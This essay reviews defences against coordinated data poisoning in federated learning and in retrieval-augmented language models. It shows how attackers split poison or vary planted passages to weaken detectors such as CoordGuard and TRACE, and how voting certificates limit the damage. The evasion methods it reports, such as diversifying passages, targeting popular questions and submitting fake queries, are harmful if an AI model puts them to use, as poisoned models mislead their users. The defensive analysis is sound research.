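FedGT was tested on three image datasets with a moderate number of clients. In one experiment with 15 clients and mislabelled data, the attack was much less successful against FedGT than against a rival defence based on a kind of median. The published error rates need careful reading because they divide the number of missed attackers by the number of *all* clients. Missing all three attackers among 15 clients would count as an error rate of 20%, although recall would be zero.

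Group testing assumes that one attacker is enough to make a group test positive. Dividing the poison makes this less likely. The table returns to the earlier 100-parameter example, in which a lone attacker has poisoned half of its data or four attackers split the same poison. Averaging a group's updates shrinks the attack but also reduces random variation:

| What the server tests | Lone attacker | Four attackers splitting the poison |
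|---|---|---|
| One attacker's own update | 10 | 2.5 |
| A group of four with one attacker | 5 | 1.25 |
| A group of four with all four attackers | – | 5 |
| All 20 clients together | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The figures are in standard deviations and assume that the server knows which direction to examine. Dividing the poison among the attackers does not affect a test on all 20 clients, because their combined update contains the same total. That test can show that somebody attacked, but not who. Testing the four attackers together would give a much stronger signal, but a random group of four has only a 1-in-4,845 chance of being that group.

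### Recovering one client's signal from group totals

*FedAttr* (2026) also works under secure aggregation, but estimates each client's update separately. To study client 1, the server asks for the total of a random group that includes it and the total of another random group that doesn't. If the groups are {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4}, subtracting the totals gives

update of client 1 + update of client 2 − update of client 4

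The updates from clients 2 and 4 are noise in this difference. Over many random pairs of groups, every update other than client 1's is added about as often as it is subtracted, so the average difference approaches client 1's update. The server redraws groups in which the other updates would cancel too completely, because the difference would then reveal client 1's update exactly.

The goal is to find clients who trained on watermarked documents without permission. The owner of the documents has a detector for the watermark, but the shared model already carries traces of it from earlier rounds. Applying the detector directly to a model that includes an honest client's update therefore gives false alarms, with a false positive rate of 57% in the experiments. *FedAttr* scores the shared model before and after adding the estimated update and uses the difference, *z*ₜ. It then combines the differences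 over *T* rounds:

*Z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*_T) / √*T*

If a client that used the documents averages one standard deviation per round, its combined score is 2.2 after five rounds and 4 after sixteen. In the experiments, recall reached 100% with no false positives within five rounds, and the extra work increased training time by 6.3%.

However, *FedAttr* assumes that all clients follow the training procedure, so these results don't show that it would identify poisoners. Attackers could weaken the combined score by behaving honestly in some rounds. Someone investigating poisoning also has no equivalent of a watermark detector until someone reports a harmful output. If four clients divided the documents so that each had a quarter of the signal, the method would need sixteen times as many rounds to reach the same combined score.

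### Coordination as evidence

Attackers who share a goal have to push the model towards the same behaviour, so their contributions may resemble each other. FoolsGold relies on this by reducing the influence of clients with similar updates. A larger group also gives the defender more similar pairs to find, since four attackers form six pairs and ten form 45.

Splitting the attack weakens each resemblance. Suppose a lone attacker's poison would shift its update by a distance of 1, and *k* attackers each shift theirs by 1/*k* in the same direction. The inner product of two attackers' shifts is then 1/*k*². Adding this up over all *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs gives

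(*k* − 1) / (2*k*)

which is 0.25 for two attackers, 0.375 for four and 0.45 for ten. The total evidence of coordination therefore grows slightly as attackers join, even though each pair contributes less. But the defender doesn't know which pairs to add up. Ten attackers among 100 clients account for only 45 of 4,950 pairs.

Recent studies of poisoned documents have tested whether coordination reveals attackers. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a language model looks up documents when it answers a question, and attackers plant false documents for it to find rather than poisoning its training. These studies can show whether coordinated contributions look alike and whether honest ones do too, but not whether the same detectors would work on clients' updates.

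Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a paper for a 2027 conference, planted up to three passages per question, worded differently but supporting the same wrong answer. The model read the five passages that ranked highest for each question. Their defence, CoordGuard, works in four steps:

1. It measures the similarity of each pair of passages and multiplies it by the relevance to the question of the less relevant passage.
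2. It rescales these values using their median and typical distance from the median, and links pairs that score unusually high.
3. It scores each group of linked passages by their similarity, relevance and number.
4. It removes the highest-scoring group before the model reads the passages.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the question and the clean evidence the same and varied how many poisoned passages the model received:

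| Poisoned passages | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 7% |
| 3 | 58% | 8% |

CoordGuard did worst against a single poisoned passage, because there was no other poisoned passage to link it to. It also did poorly in a separate test when attackers planted five passages and could fill every place. The attack succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 56% without a defence. One likely reason is that the median then comes from pairs of poisoned passages, so their similarity no longer looks unusual.

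CoordGuard is better at choosing which passages to remove than at recognising an attack. In its most protective setting, it removed passages for 92% of poisoned questions and 90% of clean ones. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 33% to 19%. Removing the same number of passages at random let the attack succeed 47% of the time, compared with 14% for CoordGuard on the same questions, so its choice of passages mattered. A more cautious setting, using a different measure of similarity, kept accuracy on clean questions at 32% but let the attack succeed 33% of the time.

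*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another detector, TRACE, which looks for words that recur across documents. TRACE first finds the words in each document that make the model most likely to answer. It keeps phrases that appear in enough of the documents, then checks whether the same words remain influential when the phrase itself is the answer. With five retrieved documents and a balanced setting, it flagged 88% of attacks in which all five were poisoned and 13% of clean retrievals.

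At the same setting, recall fell to 23% when three of the five documents were poisoned and to 10% when only one was. Much of this fall comes from TRACE's threshold, which required a phrase to appear in at least four documents. Three poisoned documents can't meet it unless a clean document also contains the phrase. With looser thresholds, recall for three poisoned documents rose to 90%.

Looser thresholds also raised recall for attacks using a single poisoned document to 68%, but TRACE identified the attackers' answer in fewer than 8% of those attacks. Most of the alarms may therefore have been largely unrelated to the poison. Chen and colleagues accept that TRACE is unsuited to such attacks.

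Honest documents also agree with each other, especially about facts. On 17 questions for which at least three clean documents supported the correct answer, TRACE's false positive rate was 39%. Retrieving more documents made this problem worse. When the five poisoned documents were among 20 retrieved, recall was 99%, but the false positive rate was 85%.

### Coordinated poison and honest interest

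CoordGuard and TRACE examine documents after someone has asked a question. A filter that checks documents as they arrive has less information, because the questions they will be used to answer aren't yet known. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) argue that such a filter can't reliably distinguish coordinated poisoned documents from a legitimate batch on a narrow topic.

The researchers started with a filter that rejects any document likely to appear in answers to many unrelated questions. Ten planted documents, each relevant to only one target question, passed this filter and took all ten places in the search results. When they wrote the documents as ordinary text, the model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targets.

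Checking batches of documents for near-duplicates caught this attack every time, with a 1% false positive rate, but attackers could avoid the check by making their documents less alike. Pathak and Sharma then added a test for documents that would answer the same sample questions. This reduced the number of places attackers could take undetected from ten to about 4.5. Adjusting the thresholds didn't reduce it further without flagging many honest batches.

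The theoretical argument applies to any filter that uses only the arriving documents and the sample questions. The filter's recall, the share of attacks it catches, can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of attack batches and honest batches. If that distance is 0.05, a filter with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 6% of attacks.

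To see how large the distance is in practice, the researchers trained a classifier on thousands of batches. It separated attacks perfectly from ordinary batches of documents. But it caught only 4.2% of attacks, at a 1% false positive rate, when the honest batches had been moved to the same sparsely covered places that attackers would choose. The importance of this failure depends on how often real uploads land in such places, and a different classifier might still detect the attacks.

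The defender has more information once people start asking questions. Many different questions retrieve documents on a genuine new topic, while planted documents appear almost only for their target question. A detector that looked for recent documents that few queries retrieved caught every attack at a 1% false positive rate. Pathak and Sharma warn that attackers could evade it by targeting popular questions, adding documents slowly or submitting fake queries. As in traceback, the defender does better after learning what the poison is meant to affect.

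### What it costs attackers to look different

Attackers who know that a defender looks for similar contributions can make theirs more varied. The evidence is mixed on whether this weakens the attack enough to force them to choose between succeeding and avoiding detection.

Attackers can make poisoned documents less coordinated with little loss of effectiveness. When Li, Guo and Xu generated less coordinated passages, the attack still succeeded 55% of the time without a defence, about as often as the standard attack. With CoordGuard, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 17% for the standard attack. These figures come from slightly different tests, so the comparison is approximate.

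Varying the passages does not always help attackers evade detection. When each passage gave a different reason for the same wrong answer, the attack's success rate rose from 56% to 68% without a defence, but CoordGuard still held it to 14%. It could link the passages because they all mentioned the subject of the question. Paraphrasing alone made the passages easier to detect.

Pathak and Sharma's attackers lost more of their places, over half in the main test. But they kept between 7.6 and 9.3 of the ten places in repeat tests with five different systems for measuring document similarity.

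Avoiding detection as a group seems harder when attackers poison training. Datta and Shadbolt's backdoors mostly failed once the triggers were dissimilar, and evading FoolsGold could take many extra attackers. No study described here measures how much variety attackers need to avoid detection when they divide a fixed amount of poison.

### Voting without identifying attackers

A trainer can also limit the damage without identifying the attackers, by dividing the clients into separate groups, training one model on each group's data, and deciding each answer by a vote among the models. An attacker can influence only the model trained on its own group's data. SafeNet uses the smallest possible groups, training a separate model for each client.

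Suppose 100 clients form 25 groups of four. On one image, 18 models vote "stop" and 7 vote "speed limit". If *t* groups contain an attacker, the attackers can have changed at most *t* votes. Each changed vote can take one from "stop" and add one to "speed limit", so the winner is certain to be the same with or without the attackers' data if

18 − *t* > 7 + *t*

This holds for up to five groups. With six, the result could be 12 to 13. In general, for the guarantee to hold, the margin between the top two answers must be more than twice the number of groups that contain an attacker. This guarantee is called a *certificate*, and it applies to one input at a time.

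The certificate doesn't depend on how much poison each attacker contributes:

| Attackers | Total poisoned samples | Groups containing an attacker | Answer certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 1 | Yes |
| 5, in separate groups | 2,500 | 5 | Yes |
| 6, in separate groups | 2,500 | 6 | No |
| 6, in two groups | 2,500 | 2 | Yes |
| 6, in separate groups | 6 | 6 | No |

A lone attacker can change only one vote, however many samples it poisons. Dividing the same poisoned samples among six clients in separate groups is enough to lose the certificate, even though each client holds only a sixth of them. If the trainer assigns clients to groups at random, there is a 39% chance that at least two of the six share a group, which would preserve the certificate.

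An attack can still fail after the certificate is lost. Six poisoned samples would probably change no votes. If a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents to work in each model, changing six votes takes 1,500. Attackers who spread only 250 across six groups would have about 42 in each, too few to plant the backdoor in any of them. Voting can therefore increase the amount of poison a divided attack needs, even though the certificate doesn't take that amount into account. The 1,500 figure is only illustrative, because models trained on less data might need less poison.

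The correct answer's lead in the vote matters as much as the number of attackers. Li, Guo and Xu tested RobustRAG, a defence that asks the model to answer from each retrieved passage separately and takes the most common answer. The attack succeeded 23% of the time with one poisoned passage out of five and 52% with two, although most passages were still clean. Two poisoned passages that agree can win if the other three each lead to a different answer.

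Even a unanimous vote among 25 models can withstand attackers in at most 12 groups, so 13 attackers among 100 clients could rule out any certificate. Using more groups raises this limit, but each model then learns from fewer clients and is likely to be less accurate. Honest clients with unusual data may also be outvoted on cases that only their groups' models recognise.

Voting leaves the attackers in the system, but it can help an investigator find them later. If six of the 25 models give the attackers' answer to a harmful input, the investigator can start with the 24 clients that trained those six models instead of all 100.
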